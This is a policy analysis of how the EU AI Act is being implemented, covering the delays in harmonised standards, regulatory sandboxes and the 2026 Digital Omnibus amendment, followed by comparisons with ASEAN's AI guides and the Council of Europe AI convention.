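The Act follows the approach that EU product-safety law has used since 1985. The European Commission described it in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies to write a standard. It then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

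For AI, the Commission chose two of these bodies, CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC. It left out the third, ETSI. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, this was reportedly because the Commission thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points to the code of practice instead. But EPRS notes that only a harmonised standard gives a provider the presumption of conformity.

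Companies do not have to follow a standard, and an authority can still prove that a system breaks the law even if it follows one. Most companies will probably follow the standards anyway, because otherwise they would have to defend their own methods in every country where they sell.

If a standard is missing or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

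### Robustness, from the article to a test

A robust system keeps working properly when its input contains errors or inconsistencies. The Estonian company first has to work out what that means for a hiring program. CVs arrive with typing errors, in different layouts and with different names for the same job, and none of this should decide who gets an interview. The company could test for it as follows:

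1. Run the program on 1,000 CVs it has not seen before and record which applicants it shortlists.
2. Copy each CV and add a few typing errors, change the layout or replace a job title with a synonym, leaving the qualifications as they were.
3. Run the program on the copies and count how many decisions change.
4. Compare the result with a limit chosen in advance, both for all applicants and for groups such as older people.
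5. Record the method and the results in the technical documentation.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 decisions change, or 4%. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 5%. If 100 of the CVs came from people over 55 and nine of those decisions changed, the rate is 9% for the older applicants and 3.4% for everyone else.

The company now has precise figures but no rule for judging them. One authority might accept the 4%, while another might reject the program because of the 9%. Buscemi and colleagues find no consensus on compliance thresholds for robustness, accuracy, bias or explainability in a given context, so expert judgment will determine much of the assessment.

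Even choosing how to measure accuracy is difficult. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a program that rejects everyone is right 95% of the time.

A standard could specify the test and the measure, but a single error limit for all uses would make little sense, since an error rate that is tolerable in recruitment may be dangerous in a diagnostic tool. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee writing the AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on the process than on a specific outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A process-focused standard might require the Estonian company to choose, justify and document its own limit. Programs might then differ in robustness even though the paperwork would look the same in every country.

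The Commission's checklist for accepting a standard goes further and requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and reproducible tests that show compliance objectively.

### Who writes the standards

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, including some from outside the EU, such as those of Norway and the United Kingdom. In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Each national body has a committee that follows JTC 21's work and prepares the country's position, as Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) explain in *European AI Standards*. National bodies also send experts to the working groups that draft the standards, where the experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.

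A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone from a member country can comment through its national body, even if they don't belong to that body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes count for more.

A multinational can help draft standards and also help form national positions on them, because it can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of people from seven countries raising their hands to support much the same view, when "they all have the same line manager". Weighting votes by country does little to limit a company's influence if it helps to shape several countries' positions.

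Taking part requires membership fees and a lot of staff time, which a small company can rarely spare. Even reading a draft can cost money. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charged at least €149.80 for the draft on quality management while collecting comments on it.

The EU funds some groups that represent weaker interests in standards work. Its average yearly grants, which are not limited to AI, are €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, receives €1.65 million. It also leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so small companies have some influence over the most important texts.

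### The missed deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds faults |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends its request and extends the deadline |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286, on quality management |
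| 14 October 2026 | The Commission publishes the reference, which makes EN 18286 a harmonised standard |

The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The committee had about 35 pieces of work in progress in early 2025, and it could not simply adopt existing international standards. The Commission examined one, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, and found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its aim differ from the Act's. Broadly, the standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people.

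The drafts also needed a lot of revision. Two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

The Commission is partly responsible. It made its request a year before the Act was final, so the committee began work on a law that was still changing. After two years the committee had not finished, and the amended request left it about two more months.

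In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards by allowing publication straight after a successful enquiry, without the separate formal vote, and by asking a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes a new timetable that strictly limits the time for resolving comments. These measures save months, but they give national bodies and smaller groups fewer chances to change a text.

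EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise, control and document its work on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Estonian company could follow the standard completely and still not know how robust its hiring program has to be.

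It is also unclear whether the presumption extends to Article 17. The Commission's 2025 request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system, while Article 17 concerns the company. But the Commission evidently thinks a standard can give the presumption for Article 17 too, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose.

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI and concluded that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. The interviewees had an interest in longer deadlines, and Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association. The first of the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027, so if companies do need 12 months, they needed the remaining standards by December 2026. In October, all but one were still under development, so even a shorter estimate would leave little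 time.

Some companies have coped with the uncertainty in other ways, including avoiding high-risk products, vague compliance and deliberate non-compliance, according to a study based on 15 interviews and a workshop (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025). The companies and civil society groups in the study disagreed about much of the Act, but both asked for harmonised standards.

### Private bodies and fundamental rights

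Standards committees decide questions such as how easily a toy may catch fire. Under the AI Act, they also have to say how a provider should detect and reduce discrimination. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked, "But how can you technically translate human rights into standards?" Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out that a company could complete every required step and its system might still cause harm.

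Critics object to private bodies answering such questions, especially if industry dominates them. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who said online that they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together made up 55% of the group. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives were European, but Microsoft and IBM had four each.

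The Commission replies that the work needs technical expertise from industry and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cites a survey the committee began in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants.

Neither figure is reliable. The campaigners could count only people who advertised their role. The survey covers only those who answered, and its results are on a closed platform. Some of the survey's "independents" may also be consultants. In January 2025, the Commission itself told the campaigners that industry still made up the majority.

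Headcounts do not measure influence either. Shrishak said that working groups often start from an empty page, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends or whom they work for. On CEN and CENELEC's platform, even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are different, because a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal.

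Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful. She also encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

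The Commission has real control over the result. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work, it can refuse a finished standard, and Parliament or a member state can object after publication. These checks can stop a bad standard, but the public still cannot see who argued for a weak test or what alternatives the experts rejected. Secrecy is therefore a stronger objection than industry's presence, because a committee without AI companies would struggle to write a usable test.

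### How a regulatory sandbox works

Regulatory sandboxes originated in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, modelled on clinical trials, so that new companies could test products on a small scale with the regulator's advice. By 2024, 19 EU member states had a sandbox for financial technology, according to Ahern's *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025).

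The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A state can set it up alone or with others, or join an existing one that serves its companies equally well. Small companies have priority and normally take part free of charge.

A company and the authority first agree on a plan that states what the company will test, for how long and with what safeguards. The company then develops and tests its system while the authority advises it on risks and the Act's requirements. If a serious risk appears and the company cannot reduce it, the authority can stop the test. At the end the authority writes an exit report on the results, and the company can ask for written proof of what it did.

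A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for breaches during the test, though it remains liable to anyone it harms. Some financial sandboxes relax the rules for participants, but Ahern notes that AI sandboxes cannot.

Other countries have to recognise participation in a sandbox, but they don't have to accept the conclusions of the authority that runs it. The Act requires that participation have the same legal effects throughout the EU, and market surveillance authorities and certifiers must take exit reports "positively into account". If the Estonian authority accepted the 4% error rate in its sandbox, the Portuguese authority would have to consider the exit report but could still find the program too unreliable for older applicants. An exit report does not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard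 gives.

Ahern therefore expects some companies to prefer following standards, especially if they worry about showing a regulator confidential information. But most of the standards do not exist yet, which makes official advice on a particular system more valuable.

### Spain and Denmark

Spain created its pilot by royal decree in November 2023 and based the requirements on the Act, which was still a draft. In 2025 it selected 12 high-risk systems. The authorities advised the participants, who assessed their own compliance, and Spain used the experience to write practical guides for other companies.

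Denmark opened its sandbox in 2024 under its data protection authority and its Agency for Digital Government. It accepted only two projects in the first round and began with advice on data protection law.

Spain and Denmark both called their programmes AI sandboxes, but participants in Spain practised meeting the future high-risk requirements, while those in Denmark mainly learned whether they could lawfully use personal data. The Spanish approach probably helps more companies, because those outside the pilot can also use its guides. The Danish approach gives a few companies detailed answers about data protection law, which already binds them. Neither pilot tests how well the Act's own sandbox rules work, since both began before those rules applied.

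### Capacity and shopping between sandboxes

Ahern examined the preparations of all 27 member states in June 2025 and warned that their different approaches could lead to different interpretations of the Act. Companies might then choose the sandbox with the most convenient advice. Governments have a reason to compete, because an early and attractive sandbox can draw AI companies to the country. The same authorities may also have to promote innovation, advise companies and later enforce the law against them.

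The risk that companies will seek out lenient sandboxes remains a prediction, and the weak legal effect of an exit report limits it. A company gains little from a lenient sandbox if authorities elsewhere can reject the report's conclusions. The risk would grow if overworked authorities began to treat foreign exit reports as certificates.

A more immediate problem is that sandboxes need many expert staff for each company they help, and the authorities that would run them are often small. Evidence from finance is mixed. Ahern cites studies that link sandboxes to more investment in financial technology companies, but policymakers disagree about whether sandboxes increased competition. According to the World Bank, innovation hubs, which answer companies' questions without supervising a test, may help far more small firms than sandboxes do.

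The wider benefits are also uncertain. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found little evidence that lessons from individual companies improved regulation in general. They recommend that authorities define their aims in advance, keep negative results and report evidence in comparable forms. For the hiring program, that would mean publishing the robustness test and the limit the authority accepted, with business secrets removed, so the next authority could start from the same test. The Act lets authorities publish an exit report only if the company agrees.

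## The 2026 amendment: postponement and the exemption for machinery

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the Act, less than nine months before its central part, the main rules for high-risk systems, was due to apply. It did so because no harmonised standard was ready and many countries had no authority to enforce the rules. The amendment was called the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is a law that changes several others at once). It reopened a bargain that the governments had approved unanimously 18 months earlier, and gave those who had lost arguments in 2023 another chance to make them.

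### Lateness and competitiveness

Two complaints led to the amendment. The first was practical. According to Recital 40 of the European Union's final text, delays in issuing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities put the rules at risk and would have raised the cost of compliance. The Commission itself missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as Denmark pointed out during the negotiations.

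The other complaint was that the EU regulates too much. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, described the number and complexity of EU digital laws as an obstacle to growth in a report on European competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission at first ruled out any pause. Germany sent its own position paper on 23 October, four weeks before the Commission's proposal.

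The Commission's proposal mostly offered more time. This addresses the complaint that the standards are late, without changing the requirements. But if the requirements are too heavy, more time only postpones the problem.

### Eight months from proposal to law

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the amendment |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council adopts its negotiating mandate |
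| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions |
| Late April | A trilogue ends without agreement |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal shortly after 4 a.m. |
| 13 May | The ambassadors in Coreper confirm it |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the text |
| 29 June | The Council approves the text |
| 8 July | The presidents of both institutions sign it |
| 24 July | The EU publishes it, and it enters into force three days later |

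The original Act took more than three years. The negotiators of the amendment all faced the same deadline of 2 August, when the old high-risk rules would have applied. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Cyprus, which held the Council Presidency, wanted an agreed text by May. By mid-April, Parliament and the Council had settled many technical details but not the political questions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* reports that the second trilogue failed to produce a compromise. The amendment entered into force six days before the deadline.

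Support in Parliament fell between the March and June votes. According to the European Parliament's announcement, 423 members voted in favour in June, 57 voted against and 174 abstained. The votes in favour made up 65% of those taking part, compared with 89% in March and 85% for the Act itself in 2024. The totals do not show whether the abstainers thought the deal went too far or not far enough.

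### Four positions compared

The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 May, shows the three institutions' positions and the draft agreement side by side in four columns.

| Issue | Commission | Parliament | Council | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Start depends on a Commission decision; December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same fixed dates | Same fixed dates |
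| AI in machinery | No change | Machinery and 11 other product sectors leave the Act's direct rules | No change | Only machinery leaves |
| AI Office | Exclusive power over systems that a company builds on its own model, and over AI in very large platforms | Wider power, but not exclusive | Wider exclusive power, with exceptions | Mostly the Council's version |
| Sexual images without consent | No ban | Ban | Ban from February 2027 | Ban from December 2026 |

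### Fixed dates

The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on when it judged standards and other support to be adequate. The rules would have applied six months after that decision for uses such as recruitment, and by December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products, they would have applied after 12 months, and by August 2028 at the latest.

Most governments that commented on the Commission's proposal to tie the dates to the readiness of standards disliked it. The Council of the EU collected written comments from 21 governments in February 2026, and Denmark, Estonia, Germany and Ireland all asked for fixed dates so that companies could plan. Parliament also wanted fixed dates. The negotiators then adopted the Commission's outer limits as the fixed dates, so companies get the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready early.

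For hiring, credit and other uses listed in Annex III, the delay is also longer than Germany had requested. Germany wanted 12 months for all high-risk systems, which would have brought these uses under the rules in August 2027. Austria wanted to delay only the penalties, which would have let authorities advise companies and order corrections from August 2026 without fining anyone. That was a sensible idea, but it would not have helped with the missing standards, and Austria had not yet appointed a market surveillance authority.

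The duty to mark AI-generated content led to a smaller dispute of the same kind. The Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply. Poland called the original date of August 2026 a "key red line", because unmarked fakes could influence elections, and Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain also opposed the delay. Poland offered to accept 2 November 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Parliament chose the same date. The negotiators settled on 2 December.

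### How machinery left the Act's direct rules

Annex I of the Act divides EU product laws into two lists. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, manufacturers must follow the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU instead writes corresponding requirements into the product laws. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

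A factory robot may use a camera and a trained model to stop its arm when a worker comes too close. Under the original Act, its manufacturer would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023. Now only the Machinery Regulation will contain the detailed requirements. The Commission must add AI requirements to it by delegated act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the rules for AI in other products. These added requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the manufacturer can rely on those written for the AI Act.

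Manufacturers of machinery must still meet most of the Act's requirements for manufacturers, even though machinery is exempt from most of its text. However, the Act's scale of fines no longer covers these systems, and countries will set penalties under the machinery rules. The list of rules to transfer also omits the Act's duties for deployers, including an employer's duty to tell workers about a high-risk system before using it. National labour law may impose similar duties, though probably not in every country.

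The protection now depends on how well the Commission writes the delegated act. The delegated act must provide a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, and Parliament or the Council can reject it. But it takes the form of health and safety requirements. These can easily include a safety rule for the robot, or a rule against a machine that recognises workers with darker skin less reliably, if the result is an injury. Harm to a person's rights without any danger to health would be harder to include.

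### Germany and the other industries

The four-column document does not attribute the machinery clause to any government, but Germany is the most likely sponsor. Germany has the EU's largest machinery industry, and in its February comments it asked for an extra year for generators intended exclusively for industry under another part of the amendment, the marking duty. After the deal, Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that the German government had hoped for more improvements but would approve the result in Coreper.

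Germany did not get everything it asked for. Besides the shorter delay, it had wanted the AI Board to approve any update to the Commission's guidelines, which would have given governments a veto over how the Commission interprets the Act. The final text does not give the Board this power.

Parliament wanted to move all 12 product sectors out of Section A, arguing that overlapping requirements raised costs without protecting people any better. The Council, in its mandate, proposed moving none. Moving one sector was a compromise, and machinery was a practical choice. The Machinery Regulation is recent and already covers safety components that learn, whereas some of the other product laws are directives, which would need changes in national law. Governments had more reason to keep medical devices under the Act, because errors in medical AI can harm patients who have no way of noticing them.

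The official reasons are less convincing. Recital 42 refers to the "specific nature" of machinery and to possible overlaps between the two laws. Yet according to recital 37, the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". If that is true of the laws on lifts and medical devices, it is hard to see why it would not be true of the law on machinery.

The other industries received smaller concessions:

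- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does. It can then limit the Act's matching requirements for that product.
- AI that only improves convenience, performance or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A lift's energy-saving program will normally fall outside the high-risk rules.
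- A product does not become high-risk because it needs an outside check for a reason unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference.
- The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the Act with product laws by 1 August 2027.

The first of these could matter most, because medical device manufacturers may eventually get much of the exemption that machinery manufacturers got, though only requirement by requirement and only if the Commission finds equivalent protection. The industries that failed to win an exemption in May therefore have good reason to keep lobbying.

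### The AI Office and the new ban

All three institutions wanted a stronger AI Office, but they disagreed about how much power national authorities should give up. Parliament removed the word "exclusively" from the Commission's text. It also wanted the authority in a platform's home country to serve as a second enforcer, able to act if the Commission had not opened a case about the same breach. The Council kept the Office's exclusive power but protected several fields where governments have their own supervisors, such as finance, policing and the courts. The Council's version mostly prevailed. Parliament obtained a promise of adequate resources for the Office, but not the guarantee of sufficient permanent expert staff that it had wanted in the article itself.

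The Netherlands had also insisted that the law, rather than a later Commission act, should set the fines the Office can impose on providers of AI systems, and the final text does.

The ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent came from Spain, which proposed it in the Council, rather than from the Commission. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, though Ireland wanted careful drafting and Slovenia warned against duplicating other EU laws. Finland opposed adding any new prohibition because the debate might delay the amendment until August. In Parliament's statement on the May deal, one of its negotiators called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate".

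Many ordinary image generators can produce such images, so the ban applies to a provider only if the system is intended to make them, or if it predictably produces them without major technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator with effective filters remains legal, but a deployer who deliberately uses it to make such an image breaks the law. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, while a parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

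### What nobody reopened

The amendment changes about 40 articles but leaves out the two subjects that nearly prevented agreement in 2023. General-purpose model providers have the same duties and the same threshold for systemic risk, and police can use live face recognition under the same conditions as before. Governments had fought over these clauses for months and, with a deadline in August, evidently preferred the old compromise to another fight.

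On two other points, the Commission did not get all the changes it wanted. One was the Act's requirement that companies make sure their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage training, and the Council largely agreed. Parliament insisted on a duty for companies, and the final text keeps one, but it only requires them to support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing any particular level.

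The Commission also wanted to end registration for systems on the high-risk list that their providers judge harmless. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement, but providers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons. Italy had objected that authorities need this summary to decide which cases to examine. Authorities can still ask the provider for its full assessment, but members of the public who look up a hiring program will see only that the provider has claimed an exemption, not why.

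### What critics thought of the result

Supporters of lighter regulation were disappointed. *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* (Markeviciute, 2026) criticises the amendment for lacking ambition and says attention had already turned to a second set of proposals on data. The final delay of 12 to 16 months was a partial success for companies that had asked for a two-year pause.

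In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions warned that the Commission's wider digital package would weaken people's rights. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler procedures in January 2026 but asked for stronger safeguards. The Commission had proposed letting companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where "necessary" to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, but Parliament and the Council restored the original Act's stricter test, "strictly necessary". They also agreed to extend this permission to other AI systems under the same conditions. Austria, one of the most protective governments, told the Council that its concerns about citizens and consumers remained unresolved.

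The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. "Cosmetic" is a fair description of the changes to those demands, since the core requirements for most systems are nearly the same as before, but it understates the amendment as a whole, which moved an entire industry to another law, added prohibitions and gave the AI Office powers that national authorities had expected to exercise.

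### Repair or reward

A favourable reading is that revising a common law keeps it working. Without the amendment, the high-risk rules would have applied in August 2026, including in countries that had no authority to enforce them, so enforcement would have been uneven from the start. Companies would also have had no standards to follow. The EU instead moved the date for all 27 countries, and no government left the common system or adopted its own timetable. The speed of the negotiations also supports this reading.

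The 2026 amendment is better described as a successful emergency repair than as the Act's planned revision. A general report on how the Act is working is due in August 2029, when the high-risk rules should have been in force for some time, but the amendment came before anyone had experience of applying them.

A less favourable reading is that the EU rewarded companies for waiting. Those that had prepared for August 2026 spent money early, while those that had waited gained up to 16 months. The exemption for systems already on the market increases this advantage, because the amendment makes clear that selling one unit in time protects later units of the same model. Suppose the Estonian company launches its new hiring program in November 2027 instead of early 2028. It can then keep selling the program to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it leaves the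 design largely unchanged. Under the original dates, it would have had to launch before August 2026 to do this. Spain argued unsuccessfully that all older systems should have to comply by August 2030, because they would otherwise be "devoid of effective regulatory oversight". However, software companies often update their products, so many will lose the protection sooner than a lift manufacturer would.

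Governments gained less from being late. Germany asked for more time to appoint authorities, or at least a pause before the Commission could take late governments to court, and Ireland suggested considering this. The amendment grants neither. It gives governments an extra year to open regulatory sandboxes, though the Council had wanted 16 months. Late governments had little to fear anyway, because the Commission had been slow to start proceedings against them.

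Neither reading explains the machinery exemption well. Machinery manufacturers were no further behind than the makers of toys or medical devices, and the exemption did not speed up the standards. They got it because Parliament wanted to exempt every product sector and machinery had a suitable law of its own. Support from a large government probably helped. This was ordinary bargaining, but other industries can now cite the exemption as a precedent.

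The postponement creates a similar problem, because companies that help write the standards can benefit when the standards are late. There is no evidence that any of them caused a delay on purpose. The rules will now apply on fixed dates whether or not the standards are ready, so companies have less to gain from delay, but only if they believe the dates will hold. Parliament and the Council have already moved the dates once, in eight months, and could do so again in 2027.

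## Agreements on AI among other groups of countries

In the EU, Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can change a law that applies in all 27 countries. Elsewhere, governments have mostly agreed on voluntary guidance or on treaties that bind a country only if its government chooses to join.

The agreements with the most members place the fewest obligations on them. In 2019 the OECD adopted the first recommendation on AI agreed between governments. All 38 OECD members and eight other countries accepted it, and the G20 based its own principles on it. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI that covers 193 countries. Golpayegani and colleagues describe both recommendations as political commitments without legal force. Governments decide how to carry them out, and companies have no legal duty to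 follow them.

### ASEAN's voluntary guides

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 members, including Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam. Under its charter they decide by consultation and consensus, so a single government can hold up a common text.

Until 2024, ASEAN countries dealt with AI mainly at the national level, according to Fulcrum, a Singaporean site for regional analysis. ASEAN (2024) counted six members with national AI policies. Singapore alone had issued 25 governance initiatives, while Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had developed AI strategies.

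ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a common guide on AI governance and ethics in Singapore on 1–2 February 2024. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, human-centricity and accountability (ASEAN, 2024). It advises organisations to set up internal responsibilities for AI, decide how closely people need to be involved in a decision, manage the system in operation, and communicate with those affected. For example, a company with an AI hiring program might name a manager responsible for it, have a person review each rejection, keep checking the results and tell applicants that it uses AI. The guide also contains recommendations for national governments and for the region.

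The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* notes that adopting ASEAN's AI guide is entirely voluntary and that the guide does not replace any country's laws. If the Estonian company from the earlier examples sold its hiring program in Singapore and Vietnam, it could follow the guide in both countries but would only have to obey their national laws. ASEAN calls the approach market-driven. Fulcrum welcomed the flexibility, especially in how the guide matches human oversight to risk, and called the guide a crucial first step.

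A second guide, on generative AI, followed in January 2025. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025), it gives advice on six risks identified in the first guide. Its policy areas include security, tracing where content comes from, and research on AI safety (ASEAN, 2025). It is aimed more at governments than the first guide was, but it is also voluntary. Juwita's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025) describes the recommendations as a starting point for bringing members' policies closer together.

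An ASEAN working group on AI governance develops the guides, which create no duties for it to enforce. *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page by Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, lists the United States, China and the EU among the group's partners, along with Microsoft, Google and UNESCO.

### ASEAN's digital trade agreement

ASEAN's binding commitments on AI are part of a trade agreement, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). Governments began to negotiate it in September 2023. Officials concluded the talks at a meeting on 27–29 May 2026, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026) reports, and ministers signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November.

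*ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes DEFA as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows between countries, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It will enter into force in mid-May 2027, 180 days after the signing, and replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

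AI is only one of many subjects in ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *ASEAN member states conclude negotiations on landmark Digital Economy Framework Agreement* groups AI with financial technology and the protection of source code as new areas for ASEAN. Source code clauses in trade agreements usually stop governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of selling in their market, often with exceptions for regulators. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets authorities see the code of high-risk systems as a last resort.

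The first projects will probably not concern AI. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as possible priorities. The governments' main aim is growth. Rahmat Lim & Partners mention studies in which DEFA doubles the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030. Cepeda cites a forecast by Google, Temasek and Bain that puts it at $368 billion in 2026 and just over $1 trillion by 2035. The studies may define the digital economy differently, but the gap is too large to treat the higher figure as likely.

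Gan acknowledged that the members differ widely in infrastructure, regulation and business readiness. DEFA therefore lets countries start a project when they are ready and others join later. A few governments could agree to let data in one sector move freely between them, with safeguards for privacy and national security. The ASEAN Charter already allows such flexible participation in economic commitments if all members agree. Gan said that this approach allows ASEAN to progress "not at the slowest member", but it also means that the same agreement may affect countries quite differently.

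National governments will have to put DEFA into practice. ASEAN has no court comparable to the EU's Court of Justice, and disputes between governments under its economic agreements normally go to panels. A job applicant or a company with a complaint would have to rely on national law.

### A human rights treaty open to other continents

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has gone further than ASEAN by drafting a treaty on AI. The Council's members include all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey.

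The Council of Europe began work on its AI convention in May 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a committee published a feasibility study in December 2020 that discussed two kinds of treaty. An ordinary convention would impose concrete obligations and give people specific rights, while a framework convention would state broad principles and let each country decide how to carry them out. The committee thought a framework would avoid detailed duties that might be premature and rigid rules that might obstruct innovation, and that more countries would be willing to join it.

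A second committee negotiated the text at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. It included the EU and 11 countries from outside the Council of Europe: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay (Council of Europe, 2025).

The hardest bargaining took place in a drafting group that admitted only potential parties to the treaty. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, complains that this group settled some final compromises at the last stage, leaving the full committee no time for meaningful debate. The organisation does not publish governments' positions, though the campaign group Statewatch obtained some early comments. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality, saying delegates must be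 able to take positions without being quoted in public.

The resulting convention requires each country to "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human dignity, transparency, accountability and other principles. These measures should be stricter where harm is more severe or more likely. Its definition of an AI system closely matches the AI Act's, but it has no list of high-risk uses. Stoyanova argues that this makes the treaty more abstract but not necessarily weaker, because countries must read it together with human rights law. Human rights law may shape what the treaty comes to require, but the treaty does not currently tell a company how to test a hiring program.

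### The dispute over private companies

The drafts of 2022 and early 2023 applied to AI whether a public body or a company was responsible for it. They also included specific rights, such as the right to have a person review a decision and to know when one is dealing with an AI system. By July 2023 the negotiators had removed the direct rules for companies and most of these rights.

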